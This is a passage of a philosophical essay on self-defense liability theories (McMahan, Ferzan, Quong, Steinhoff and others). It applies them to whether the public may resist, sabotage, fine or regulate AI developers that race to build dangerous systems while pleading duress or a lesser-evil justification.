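Ferzan thinks that people become liable to defensive harm only by acting culpably. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, illustrates her view with two of her cases. In one, a woman loads a single bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, but the chamber turns out to have been empty. In the other, a man sees someone pointing a gun at him and kills her, but she turns out to have been an actor in a play with an unloaded gun. Both men reasonably but mistakenly believed that they were about to die, yet only the first killing seems justified. Ferzan explains this difference by saying that the first woman was culpable and the actor wasn't.

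On her account, a threatener's culpability gives the defender a right of self-defense, and that culpability must be real, not just apparent. If it is real, the defender's honest mistakes about how much force is needed do not count against the defender. The culpable person created the situation in which someone had to guess, and so should bear the consequences of a wrong guess.

According to Bazargan, Ferzan also objects that the responsibility account is unfair because it holds people liable even when they have behaved in "a cautious and admirable way". She responds to the claim that the resident gambled by saying that the resident would also have been gambling, with her own life, if she had held her fire. Bazargan answers that gambling with one's own life is morally different from gambling with someone else's.

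If duress fully excuses A, then A is not culpable, and on Ferzan's account A is not liable to be harmed. V would not be justified in shooting A, though V might be excused because of the threat to V's life. V would then be in something like A's position, since each would have a good excuse for wrongly killing the other. This is very hard to accept, because A is knowingly trying to kill V, who is minding V's own business.

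If the excuse is only partial, A is still somewhat culpable and so can be liable, and the same is true of developers. Ferzan's is the only one of the four accounts on which a developer benefits greatly if its plea of duress is fully accepted. If McMahan is right that duress never fully excuses killing, no developer whose conduct will kill people can get that benefit from duress alone.

One problem with the account is that victims usually can't tell how culpable a threatener is. McMahan changes the revolver case to show this. A villain has convinced the woman with the gun that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that the bullet is a blank and that the man is only pretending to be terrified. The villain has also convinced the man that she is a psychopath who forces people to play Russian roulette. To the man, everything looks the same as in the original case. But the woman is now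 blameless, so Ferzan has to say that the man may not kill her. The law could hardly set different rules for him in the two cases.

People who feel endangered by AI have a similar problem. They can read what a company says about the pressure it is under, but they cannot easily find out whether that pressure left it no choice. McMahan suggests that because fully innocent attackers are rare and victims can seldom identify them, it may be best for everyone to accept a rule that allows self-defense against any attacker who is not acting justly. He is not satisfied with this as a complete theory, because a useful convention cannot make a killing permissible if it is wrong for deeper reasons. It is still quite a sensible rule for a public that has to act on limited information.

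The account also has awkward consequences in war. Many soldiers on the unjust side fight because their governments have threatened, deceived or indoctrinated them, and McMahan thinks that for practical purposes they may be closer to innocent attackers than to culpable ones. If nobody is justified in using force against innocent attackers, a country might not be justified in fighting an invading army of such soldiers, a conclusion that few people other than pacifists will accept.

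Bazargan's main argument against Ferzan is an analogy with compensation. Suppose you badly injure yourself, through no fault of your own, while walking in a remote area. You break a window to get into the only cabin nearby and use the owner's bandages. You have done nothing wrong, but you still owe the owner for the window and the bandages. Bazargan concludes that people can be liable to bear costs without being culpable, and he sees no good reason to treat defensive harm differently.

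Ferzan's defenders can say that paying for a window is very different from being shot. Bazargan answers with an example in which you negligently injure yourself and a stranger, the stranger sues you for the cost of surgery, and you can then no longer afford your own. So liability to pay can end in bodily harm. But negligence is normally a kind of fault, so the example doesn't show that a blameless person can be liable to bodily harm. In his better example, you set off legal fireworks with every precaution, and a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye. Plausibly, you should pay for the injury. Together, the examples support making blameless people bear financial costs but leave it doubtful whether they are liable to violence. An excused racer could therefore be liable to a heavy fine even if Ferzan is right about killing.

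### Quong: treating people as if they had no rights

Jonathan Quong agrees with McMahan and Otsuka that liability requires responsibility but not blame. But he thinks that what makes people liable, rather than taking a risk that turns out badly, is treating others as if they lacked rights that they have. The resident in Mistake treats the man on her doorstep this way. On her evidence she may shoot, but only because she assumes that he has lost his right not to be shot. He hasn't, and by acting on her assumption she fails to give him the concern she owes him. Quong says that a careful driver makes no such assumption and so is not liable.

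A's case is less straightforward, because A knows that V has a right to live and shoots anyway. But liability depends on how A treats V, and A's shot would be permissible only if V had no right against it. V's death would save one child, which is far too little for a lesser-evil justification. A therefore treats V as if V had no right, and is liable. Duress does not seem to change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two muggers, one of whom has a partial excuse because other people have mildly coerced him, and Quong thinks that both are liable to the same amount of force. An excused racer who knows that it has no justification for endangering the public is liable for the same reason as A.

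In a 2026 article that the encyclopedia summarizes, David Clark argues that the account exempts too many people from liability. In one case, an engineer turns a trolley toward a track worker to save what look like five people on the other line but are actually mannequins. The engineer never thought the worker lacked a right to live, and was wrong only about the greater good that was supposed to outweigh that right. If liability comes from treating people as if they had no rights, the engineer isn't liable, which Clark thinks is a mistake. He makes a similar point about people who wrongly believe their act endangers nobody, such as someone who blows up a building without realizing that a caretaker is inside.

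Clark's objection matters for AI because developers who say "better us than a worse rival" reason as the engineer does. On Quong's account, a developer who sincerely but wrongly believes this would not be liable to any defensive harm. A second developer who did the same work, but admitted that the work was wrong and that the pressure was too much, would be liable. It would be strange if developers could gain protection from the people they endanger by mistakenly believing that endangering them is for the best.

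Quong has a partial answer. Someone who appeals to a lesser evil on weak evidence, or for a small expected benefit, could be said to treat other people's rights as counting for little. That would cover a developer who had not seriously checked whether its rivals were worse, but not one who had checked carefully and was still wrong. Quong would have to say that the public may resist the careful developer on some ground other than liability, and he believes there is one.

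Clark concludes, more ambitiously, that the best reading of treating someone "as if" they had no rights supports Thomson's account. That account would make mistaken developers liable whichever mistake they had made, but it would also raise the problem of the falling man again.

Bolinger argues on different grounds that some reasonable mistakes in self-defense do not violate the rights of the person who only seemed to be attacking. In her view, people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm, and social norms about what signals an attack help determine what is fair. A person who gives those signals may therefore have no complaint against someone who responds to them. This argument may protect some people in the resident's position, but it does not help developers much, because members of the public have done nothing that signals an attack.

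All four accounts assume that a threatener is liable only if they are about to violate somebody's rights. Some philosophers now reject this. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich argue that the act need only be wrong all things considered. They have in mind acts that affect which people will ever exist. Such an act can be wrong even though it is hard to say whom it wrongs, since the people it creates have lives worth living and would otherwise never have existed. If Bowen and Goodrich are right, a racer could be liable for seriously damaging the distant future as well as for endangering people alive now.

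### Resisting someone who is not liable

Even if Ferzan is right and A is fully excused, or the threatener is a falling man and Otsuka is right about him, the victim could still have an agent-relative permission to fight. Most people accept such permissions when they decide whom to help. For example, you may spend your savings on your own operation even though the money would save two strangers. Some philosophers think the extra weight you may give your own life can also justify doing harm, even to someone who has not lost the right to live.

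Quong treats this as a third justification for harming people, separate from liability and lesser evil. Lazar instead thinks that duties to the people closest to us affect what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them, so a father might be justified in killing to save his daughter even if a stranger would not be.

On these views, the victim in the well may use the ray gun even though the falling man has done nothing to deserve it and is not violating a right. But the falling man hasn't lost any rights either, and he cares about his life as much as the victim cares about theirs, so he may fire back if he has a ray gun too. Philosophers call a threatener's use of force against a defender "counter-defense." A liable threatener may not use it, because the defender does him no wrong, but when neither party is liable, each may fight the other.

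McMahan sees this as an advantage of the partiality view, at least for innocent attackers. He thinks the attacker and the victim are both innocent people "thrown together by circumstances", and neither should have to submit to the other. He notes that, odd as it sounds at first, the attacker may be justified in resisting the victim's response even though the initial attack was merely excused.

If the public had only this kind of permission, its position would be weak. People would be permitted to try to shut down a data center to save their own lives, but the company would also be permitted to post guards to drive them off. The outcome would depend on who was stronger, and governments and courts would have no obvious reason to take the public's side.

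There is reason to doubt that A or a developer could claim counter-defense so easily. Unlike the falling man, who can't stop falling, A can put the gun down, and then V would have no reason to shoot. A would lose the child by doing so, which is a terrible loss, but the criminal would impose it, not V. A developer can usually escape defensive force by stopping the dangerous work, and would normally lose much less than a child. McMahan's sympathy is for attackers who bear no responsibility for the conflict, but A and a developer who has chosen to race both bear some.

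Agent-relative permissions also create problems. If V may kill someone who is not liable, it is unclear why V may not kill a bystander, or eat the baby in the dungeon. A could claim the same permission to shoot V, who is only a bystander to the danger facing A's child. McMahan thinks this is the fundamental objection, because the real explanation of self-defense will be whatever allows partiality to count against innocent attackers but not bystanders, rather than partiality itself. Quong and Lazar have proposed further principles to protect bystanders, though these have surprising implications in many cases. If some such principle works, V may shoot A but A may not shoot V, as most people believe.

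Most people think that a victim may kill ten innocent attackers if there is no other way to survive. But it is doubtful that anyone may give their own life so much extra weight that it counts for more than ten others.

The passer-by with the rifle cannot use V's permission unless V can transfer it, but may have other reasons to intervene when there are many victims. McMahan thinks a stranger may clearly intervene against one innocent attacker who threatens ten people, but finds it implausible that a stranger may kill ten innocent attackers to save one person. The case for intervening would be much stronger against a developer that endangered millions. In a global catastrophe, almost everyone would also be defending themselves and their own families, so hardly anyone would be a stranger.

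The table gives each account's verdict on three kinds of racer. It assumes that the racer will in fact kill or gravely injure people unless someone stops it, and that it has no justification. A racer acts on a reasonable mistake if it has good but misleading evidence that its systems are safe or that stopping would make things worse. If a racer is not liable under an account, the racer's victims may still have an agent-relative permission to resist.

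| Account | Fully excused racer | Partly excused racer | Racer acting on a reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| McMahan and Otsuka | Liable if it knew of the danger | Liable if it knew of the danger | Liable if the danger was foreseeable |
| Bazargan | Liable to limited harm; more only as the lesser evil | Liable to greater harm, in line with its responsibility | Liable to limited harm; more only as the lesser evil |
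| Ferzan | Not liable | Liable, because still partly culpable | Not liable |
| Quong | Liable | Liable | Liable if the mistake is about people's rights; not if it is about the danger or the lesser evil |

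## When the developer claims to be justified, not merely excused

So far the racer has had no justification. A developer who says "better us than a worse rival" claims to have one, like the bystander at the trolley switch. If the claim holds, the developer is doing no wrong, so the endangered public can't defend its use of force by appealing to the wrongness of the act, as V could against A. The public would need another reason to fight the developer.

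Philosophers have discussed whether a victim may resist a justified attacker mostly through cases in which the victim must kill or die. Their answers range from full permission to resist to no permission at all.

### What a developer has to show

According to McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, a person has a lesser-evil justification for killing only if killing is the only way to prevent a substantially greater harm to more innocent people. A developer therefore has to show that a rival would do much more harm, that the developer has no less harmful way to prevent this, and that its account of the rival is true.

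Some invented figures show how demanding the first requirement is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful developer leads the race and 20 percent if a reckless rival does. Even if the rival is certain to take over when the careful developer stops, the danger avoided is only twice the danger imposed, whereas the bystander at the switch saves five people for the one killed. The rival may also not take over. Suppose governments would then have time to act, reducing the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent. On these figures, stopping is safer if the rival's chance of taking over is less than one in three.

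These figures also overstate the developer's case, because they are based on the assumption that its lead removes the danger from the rival. Turning the trolley takes it off the main track, but a reckless company doesn't stop training models because a careful one is ahead. If both keep building and the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 percent, which is higher than if only the rival builds. So the developer has to explain how its lead makes the rival less dangerous, perhaps through safety research that the rival will adopt or through influence on the law.

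Ferzan illustrates the second requirement in a review of Adam Hosein's work for the legal site Jotwell. You drive a sick friend to the hospital dangerously fast. He is ill enough that getting him there outweighs the risk to pedestrians, but you could have called an ambulance, which would have endangered them less. Your driving was a lesser evil but not the least evil option, and Ferzan suspects that such acts are not justified. A developer that could keep its lead while spending more on security is in the same position as the driver.

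The third requirement concerns the facts. A developer with good but misleading evidence about its rival lacks the objective justification that McMahan requires.

In the trolley case, the person who dies and the people who are saved are different people. An AI catastrophe could kill anyone, so the public both bears the risk and stands to benefit. If the developer's claim is true, most people are safer when it continues, and stopping it would not be self-defense for them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient for a fairly modest improvement in the odds, but may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the refusal is a mistake. The public is more like the competent patient, because it is able to refuse.

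According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several theorists apply a similar rule to defending others. In Jonathan Parry's version, a rescuer judging whether a defense is proportionate may not count the benefit to anyone who validly refuses it. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose also that killing one bystander is acceptable to save five people but not four. If one of the five refuses to be saved by killing the bystander, the rescuer may not throw the grenade. On this view, developers may count only the protection they give to people who want it. The obvious objection is that a small minority could deprive everyone else of protection. That is a serious problem when the willing can't be protected separately, but letting a handful of companies decide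 for everyone is hardly better.

### The bombers and the villagers

For the rest of the argument, suppose that the developer meets all these conditions. McMahan's main case is about the five-member crew of a bomber in a just war of humanitarian intervention. If they destroy a military target on the enemy's border, they will save 100 civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill, and there is no other way to save any of them. But the explosion will throw debris into a neutral country and kill the five inhabitants of a village. The crew and the villagers know all this. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon. May they shoot the plane down?

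Most people McMahan has discussed the case with think that the villagers may defend themselves. He used to defend that answer himself but now thinks that the balance of reasons is against it, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. He gives a historical example that favors the villagers. The Soviet Union wanted part of Finland's territory to protect Leningrad from the Nazis, offered a larger area in exchange, and went to war when the Finns refused. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of Leningrad. Even if this means that the Soviets had a lesser-evil justification, virtually everyone outside the Soviet Union thought that the Finns were right to fight.

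Helen Frowe's Defensive Trolley, which she adapted from a case of Quong's, raises the same problem. An engineer is about to turn a trolley away from five people and toward a workman. The workman can save himself by throwing a grenade that will kill the engineer and destroy the switch. If he does, the trolley will kill the five.

The villagers and the workman can't claim that killing is the lesser evil, because they would kill as many people as they saved and leave a larger group to die. Either the people they kill must be liable, or the villagers and the workman must have some permission of their own.

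### Whether a justified person can be liable

Steinhoff, Rodin, Hosein and Draper think the bombers are liable, because they threaten people who have a right not to be killed, and having a good reason doesn't change that. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) points out that the bombers infringe the villagers' rights by attacking, while the villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village. In *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, Steinhoff (2014) adds that the bombers can turn back, unlike the man falling down the well. The bombers force the villagers to choose between their own lives and the crew's.

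In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) compares the bombers to someone who overdraws a bank account to make a morally required donation to Oxfam. The bank may still demand repayment, because the customer's reason, however good, is not the bank's concern. Likewise, the villagers can say that the mission is not their concern. Rodin also suggests that the right not to be killed may depend on respecting the same right in others, and even a justified killing breaks that reciprocity.

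McMahan replies that if the bombers were liable, too many people would be permitted to kill them. If the bombers have lost their right not to be killed in defense of the villagers, then neutral strangers may kill them too, and so, it seems, may the enemy soldiers whose threat to the civilians made the bombing necessary. McMahan imagines that these soldiers have a change of heart and will spare the civilians whatever happens, but cannot tell the bombers. The soldiers can either shoot the plane down or let the debris fall on the village. If the bombers were liable, the soldiers presumably ought to shoot, which McMahan finds very hard to believe.

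The equivalent for AI is even stranger. The careful company is justified because the reckless one is racing. If the careful company were still liable to defensive force, the reckless one could sabotage the careful company's data centers and correctly claim to be defending the public against a company with no right to object.

McMahan holds that liability is a matter of distributing unavoidable harm justly, and that justice gives no reason to direct harm toward people who are doing what they should. Steinhoff objects that the villagers have done nothing to lose any of their rights, so it is odd to say that they keep the right to life but lose the right to defend it. This objection has some force because it shows that the villagers have a real grievance. It is less clear that the bombers lose their right to live because of that grievance, and on that point McMahan's view seems more plausible.

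However, McMahan allows that a justified person may still be liable if their own earlier wrongdoing created the conditions that now justify the harm. A developer that wrongly helped to start the race therefore can't rely on the race to protect it fully from liability.

The philosophers who think the bombers are liable disagree about what the villagers may do. Steinhoff thinks the villagers may shoot, and that the bombers may shoot back because their mission is still important enough to justify killing the villagers. Applied to AI, this view leads to the same contest of strength over a data center as when neither side is liable. Steinhoff rejects the objection that guards who shoot protesters kill them intentionally, whereas the developer only exposes the public to danger as a side effect. If a fly carries a virus that will exterminate humanity, he thinks it makes no difference whether someone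 crushes an innocent person's skull because the fly is sitting on it or because the person is blocking a sniper's view of the fly.

Rodin is more cautious, holding that liability means only that the bombers have no right against the attack. The villagers may still have to hold back because of what the mission will achieve. McMahan agrees that a person can be liable to an attack that would be wrong to make. In one of his examples, a terrorist is about to murder someone, but tonight he will also disarm a bomb that would kill hundreds. He is liable to be shot, yet a police sniper who knew about the bomb ought not to shoot him. On Rodin's view, then, it might be wrong to attack a developer's staff even if they have no right against the attack.

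According to Ferzan's review, Hosein allows the villagers to move the harm onto the bombers but not to stop the mission. For example, they could use a shield to deflect the debris into the plane after the bomb had dropped. He thinks "people should bear the costs of their own beneficence" and not push them onto others. McMahan is unsure, but thinks deflecting the debris might be permissible. He takes seriously the idea that soldiers have a professional duty to accept risks to spare bystanders, but doubts that this duty requires them to give up their lives.

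Hosein's position fits public policy better than trolley cases. On this view, the public could not shut down a justified developer, but it could make the developer bear as much of the danger as possible. It could require expensive safeguards, insurance and payments toward emergency preparations, and the developer could not object that it was only trying to help. These measures would still have to leave the developer able to do the work that makes it justified.

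### Harming the developer or disabling its equipment

McMahan thinks that the bombers are not liable, but he provisionally concludes that the villagers may still stop them if they can do so without harming the crew. Suppose the villagers have a remote control that jams the plane's bomb doors. If they use it, the crew flies home unhurt and the villagers live, but the 100 civilians die.

He argues for this with another trolley case. A man trapped on the side track has two switches. The first would send the trolley toward him and save the five people on the main track. The second would prevent a bystander from sending it toward him. Nearly everyone agrees that the man need not use the first switch to sacrifice himself. If so, it seems he may use the second to prevent someone else from sacrificing him.

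The ratio is worse in the bombers' case, with 20 people lost for each one saved, but McMahan thinks preventing a rescue counts for less than killing. If a murderer attacks you, you may not defend yourself with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders. But you may kill the murderer even if he is a surgeon who was going to save two patients tomorrow, and nobody else can save them.

The distinction applies fairly easily to AI. Shooting an engineer, or setting a fire that might trap one, harms the agent. Cutting off a data center's power without injuring anyone merely disables the means, and so does its employees' refusal to come to work. Destroying equipment is in between, because its owners lose property. In a case about someone who takes medicine to save a life, McMahan says the medicine's owner might permissibly thwart the taker, but not by inflicting "serious or substantial harm". By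 that standard, minor damage to a data center might be permissible, but not ruining the company.

McMahan sets two limits that matter here. First, only the people under threat may jam the doors. A neutral stranger may not save five people if 100 others will die as a result, and might even be permitted to stop the villagers, though not by killing them. A government that must weigh everyone's life equally seems to be in the stranger's position. Second, jamming the doors becomes wrong when enough lives depend on the mission. McMahan assumes that 100 is below the threshold but doesn't say where the threshold lies.

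Quong would let the villagers do more than jam the doors. He holds that justified threateners are not liable, but that their victims still have an agent-relative permission to resist, so the workman may kill the engineer, at least when the five will survive anyway. A member of the public could therefore use force to escape a danger from a justified developer, but this permission does not clearly extend to ending work that protects everyone else.

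McMahan's objection about bystanders applies here too. He supports it with a case in which you are fleeing a murderer and your only escape is a wobbly public bridge with someone sitting on it. You may not shake the person off, although you aren't using them and would escape just as well if they weren't there. Quong answers that the person got there first and has a claim to the space, so you would be taking something that is theirs. McMahan finds this strained, because nobody acquires that kind of claim to a public bridge by sitting on it. He adds that killing someone intentionally is harder to justify than killing someone as a side effect. If the five villagers may intentionally kill five bombers, they should also be allowed to jam the doors even if this kills six bystanders as a side effect, and few people would accept that.

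Steinhoff argues against the idea that caring about someone can justify killing for them. Quong relies on a case in which a parent turns a trolley away from a child and toward a stranger. Steinhoff agrees that the parent may do this, but only because the parent has a duty to protect the child, which would exist even if the parent secretly wanted the child dead. He imagines a fan who values a rock star's life above his own. A tiger is chasing the star and another man, Bernie, toward a boat that can carry only one of them, and Bernie is faster. The fan shoots Bernie to save the star. This looks like murder, however much the fan loves the star. The example shows that strong attachment isn't enough to justify killing, though it doesn't quite refute Quong, who could say that a person's relation to their own life is special.

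Frowe's answer is the strictest. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks the workman may not even harmlessly jam the switch, or kill the engineer to save himself once the five are safe. She argues that people must usually act on a lesser-evil justification when they can save others without sacrificing much themselves. If the engineer is morally required to turn the trolley, the workman can't also be permitted to prevent her from turning it. The engineer isn't liable, and killing her isn't the lesser evil, so the workman has no remaining ground for killing her.

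Many philosophers think the engineer may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, and Lillehammer (2023) defends this view in *Must we turn the trolley?*. One could support it by arguing that the reason to save lives and the reason not to kill are too different to balance exactly, so adding a sixth person to the main track needn't make turning the trolley a duty.

This defense gets weaker as the number of lives at stake rises. Hardly anyone would say that saving a million people is optional for the engineer. McMahan also accepts that if enough lives are at stake, the villagers must let the bombers kill them. So in a case as large as the one developers describe, he and Frowe would nearly agree. If a developer really is preventing a far greater catastrophe and has no safer way to do it, the people it endangers should probably let it continue. Steinhoff would disagree, but his answer is the least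 plausible at that scale.

### Compensation for justified harm

Even people who must put up with a justified harm may have a claim to redress. In Rodin's example, a man rushing to save an infant from falling off a cliff knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. The man did the right thing, but he owes the bystander an apology or some compensation.

The villagers could demand compensation from the bombers for their injuries, but the bombers could not demand it from villagers who had defended themselves. Steinhoff takes this difference as evidence that the bombers are liable to attack. According to Steinhoff, Frowe concedes that a justified bomber must compensate his victims but denies that the bomber is liable to attack. Steinhoff thinks the concession defeats her position. The encyclopedia has a good counterexample, in which a government demolishes houses to build a road. The government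 owes the homeowners money, but they may not fight off the demolition crew.

McMahan doubts that a person who justifiably causes damage should always pay for it. Suppose a passer-by finds a diabetic in a coma and breaks into a nearby house to get insulin. It seems unfair to make the passer-by pay, since he has already gone to some trouble. McMahan thinks the diabetic should pay because he benefited, or ideally that everyone should contribute to a common fund for such bad luck. But if the diabetic had broken in himself, he would be liable to pay the owner, because he would have been acting for his own sake.

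An AI company that races partly for profit is more like the diabetic than the passer-by. The company, its investors and its customers all benefit from the work, so they should share the cost of compensating those it harms. They can pay for fraud, cyberattacks or accidents afterward. Nobody can compensate the dead after a catastrophe, so any payment for that risk has to come earlier, for instance through a levy that funds emergency preparations. Paying would not make an unjustified risk permissible, just as leaving money to a victim's family would not make a murder permissible.

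### When every racer makes the plea

Everything so far has assumed that the developer's claim is true. But rivals can't all be the safest. If five companies each say they are, at least four are wrong, and an outsider with no other information should give each claim no more than a one-in-five chance of being true. Honest people could easily make this mistake. A company's staff see their own precautions firsthand, including the arguments and late nights behind them, but learn about those of rivals mostly from press releases and accidents.

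Someone who mistakenly believes they are justified normally has only an excuse. A developer that wrongly thinks its rival is worse endangers people without sufficient reason, even if it is sincere. It is therefore liable on McMahan's account if it could foresee the danger, though not on every account.

The developers' best reply is that a company can be justified in continuing if it is safer than whoever would take its place, even if it isn't the safest. Imagine three companies, one careful, one middling and one reckless. If the middling company stopped and the reckless one hired its researchers and bought its chips, the world might well be worse off. The middling company would then have a case for continuing, even if it wrongly thinks it is the safest. But if the careful company would take over its share of the work, the middling company would have no case. The reckless company can't make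 this reply unless someone even worse would take its place.

More than one developer could therefore be right, but each has to say who would replace it, how quickly and how completely. Saying "someone else would do it" isn't enough, because if the replacement were slower or only partial, the developer's stopping could leave more time for safety work. The developer's word is also weak evidence, since a reckless developer would have reason to make the same claim.

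McMahan describes a case in which two people are justified in trying to kill each other. Roman guards tell two prisoners that both will die unless they fight to the death. It is better for one to survive than neither, so each may fight. AI companies differ from these prisoners because no third party is forcing them all to race. Each company's justification, where it has one, consists largely of what the others are doing. The argument that rivals would fill the gap is therefore an argument against stopping one company while the others continue. If a government or a treaty could reliably stop all of them together, there would be no gap to fill, and no company could use this argument to justify continuing.

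## How much force an excuse leaves permissible

A developer that fails to show it is justified can still plead duress as an excuse. On most accounts of liability, the public may use some force to stop an excused developer. But it may have to use less force than it could against a developer with no excuse, and may even have to accept some harm to spare the excused one.

### Narrow and wide proportionality

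Force is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Using it would be disproportionate, so Victoria has to accept the slap. It would still meet the necessity condition, which requires defensive force to be the least bad available way to avert the threat. McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* that necessity is tested by comparing a use of force with other ways of averting the threat, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing.

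Defensive force has two proportionality limits: narrow proportionality limits harm to people who are liable to such force, and wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not. Bernard Goetz probably broke both in 1984, when he shot four men who had crowded around him in a New York subway car and demanded money. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats*, says that the men were liable to some defensive force, but not to as much as Goetz used. Goetz also exposed the other passengers, who were not liable, to stray bullets in a closed space.

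Narrow proportionality permits much more harm than wide proportionality. You may kill a torturer if nothing else will stop the torture, even if death is a greater harm than the torture. But you may harm a bystander only to prevent a much greater harm. If a government shuts down a dangerous AI model, the narrow limit applies to the developer's losses, while the wide limit applies to harm suffered by patients at a hospital that relies on the model. A government that cut off the hospital without warning could therefore act wrongly even if the developer had no complaint.

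### Whether an excuse lowers the limit

McMahan thinks that the more responsible someone is for a threat, the more harm a defender may do to them. He had earlier doubted that duress could fully excuse a killing, but here he allows that someone forced at gunpoint to kill an innocent person may be blameless. The person under duress is still liable to defensive force, though perhaps to less of it.

Rodin reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of excuse. Duress, like childhood or involuntary intoxication, weakens the connection between a person and what they do, while physical compulsion breaks it. So the man in the well isn't liable at all, whereas A is liable, but perhaps to less force. Rodin also thinks that people who threaten harm as a side effect are usually liable to less force than people who intend it, unless they are reckless or negligent. A intends to kill V, but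 developers don't intend to cause a catastrophe, so they can ask for leniency on this ground as well as for duress, if they have been careful.

Bazargan's rule, that a person is liable to at most the percentage of a harm for which they are responsible, quantifies this reduction. Suppose a racer threatens 100 units of harm and is 40 percent responsible, and that stopping it will inflict 60 units of harm on it. The racer is liable to 40 of those units. The other 20 are disproportionate in the narrow sense, but the public may still impose them as the lesser evil, because doing so prevents 100 units of harm to people who are not liable to any. McMahan calls this a combined justification. The racer can't complain about the first 40 units, but it keeps its right against the other 20 and may have a claim to compensation for them.

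Neither the racer nor an outsider is liable to those 20 units, so if the public could impose them on either, it is not obvious that the racer should bear them. Many people think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to overpunish a guilty one by the same amount, which suggests that the racer should. McMahan is uncertain and finds one implication disturbing. Most civilians in a country that fights an unjust war are slightly responsible for it, and may be liable to small harms such as those from economic sanctions. If that liability weakened their protection against greater harms, it would be easier to justify harming them seriously. One solution he considers is that people lose protection against further harm only in proportion to the harm they are already liable to. On that view, a chief executive might have to bear more than their share, but a customer whose subscription helped to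 pay for the model would keep nearly all the protection of a bystander.

### Quong's two muggers

Quong denies that excuses lower the amount of force a victim may use. In Muggings, his case of the two equally violent muggers, Dave has no excuse, while other people have mildly coerced Eric. Quong finds it hard to believe that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's victim may. He says the same about two men who threaten equal violence in a bar, one sober and the other mildly drunk because his friends tricked him into drinking alcohol.

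On Quong's view, the limit on defensive force depends on the strength of the right that the attacker threatens. In his example, quoted in Steinhoff (2016), *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, Albert is about to break Betty's arm, which will do her 30 units of harm. Suppose that breaking her arm would be permissible only if it saved someone else from more than 120 units. Then Betty may do up to 120 units of harm to Albert to stop him. Any excuse Albert has doesn't affect this limit. If Quong is right, a racer that endangers lives is liable to a great deal of force, and its excuse doesn't reduce that amount.

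Quong's verdict about Dave and Eric is convincing, but mild coercion is a poor test of how a serious excuse affects permissible force. Steinhoff considers coercion harsh enough to excuse a mugger completely. The victim's right is as strong as before, so Quong has to allow the same amount of force. Yet it seems that the victim should use less, and Steinhoff notes that most Western legal systems take this view. He also thinks Quong's method is circular, because people who disagree about how much force Betty may use against Albert will also disagree about how strong her right against him is.

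In Muggings, each victim faces only one attacker. Suppose Dave and Eric attack the same person, who can scare them both off by breaking either one's arm. It seems clear that the victim should break Dave's. So even if Quong is right about the upper limit, an excuse can affect what a defender should do below it.

### Sharing the harm with an innocent attacker

McMahan's main example of such a choice involves an entirely blameless attacker who will break your arm unless you stop him. You can either break both his arms and escape unhurt, or break one of his arms and suffer a broken finger. You may break both arms if the attacker is fully culpable, but McMahan thinks you arguably ought to accept the broken finger when he is innocent.

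To see why, suppose a broken arm counts as 10 and a broken finger as 1. Many philosophers think that harm to a liable person matters less than the same harm to someone who is not liable, so we can multiply harm to the attacker by a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan calls the result "morally weighted" harm, a term he borrows from Seth Lazar.

| Your choice | Harm to you | Harm to the attacker | Weighted total |
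|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Break one of his arms | 1 | 10 | 10*w* + 1 |
| Break both his arms | 0 | 20 | 20*w* |

If you ought to choose the smallest total, you should accept the broken finger rather than break both his arms when 20*w* is greater than 10*w* + 1, or when *w* is above 0.1. Above that threshold, the broken arm you spare him (10 units of harm) matters more than your broken finger (1 unit).

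The weight for a fully culpable attacker must be lower than 0.1. In another of McMahan's cases, a woman can stop a culpable killer either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. McMahan thinks she should break the killer's arm, although this does more harm in total. But even a would-be murderer's weight is above zero, because she may not kill him to avoid a painful bruise if she can stop him without hurting him.

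An excuse matters because it raises *w*. Suppose a villain's weight is 0.05. Breaking both his arms then comes to 1 and sharing the harm comes to 1.5, so you may break both. If an innocent attacker's weight is 0.3, the totals are 6 and 4, so you should share the harm. This may also explain why the two muggers seem so alike. If mild coercion raised Eric's weight only from 0.05 to 0.07, his victim could still break both his arms to save a finger, just as Dave's could.

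At weights above 0.9, doing nothing has the lowest total, so you would have to let the attacker break your arm. Hardly anyone thinks innocence protects an attacker that much, so his weight is presumably somewhere in between. If either he or you must die, any weight below 1 favors you. This fits the common-sense view, which McMahan reports, that you may kill an innocent attacker if nothing else will save you. An excuse might therefore make it wrong to break the attacker's second arm, but not to kill him when that is the only way to save your life.

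As an alternative to adding up the harms, Ford proposes in *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense* that a defender and a blameless threatener should bear roughly equal burdens and risks if that allows both to survive. The defender owes less as the threatener's culpability increases. For Thomson's drugged truck driver, Ford suggests that the defender might have to accept a broken arm to save the driver's life, but not a permanent disability. Equal shares seem fair when neither person had any choice, as with the man in the well, but too generous to A, who could put down the gun, and to a developer, who could stop training.

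### What the public must bear

Ford points out that people seldom face a strict choice between one life and another, because a defender can usually accept some loss or risk that makes the attacker more likely to survive. This is especially true of the public's dealings with AI companies. Fines, bans and sanctions normally take money, market position or freedom of action from a company, and a company can cancel a training run without anyone dying.

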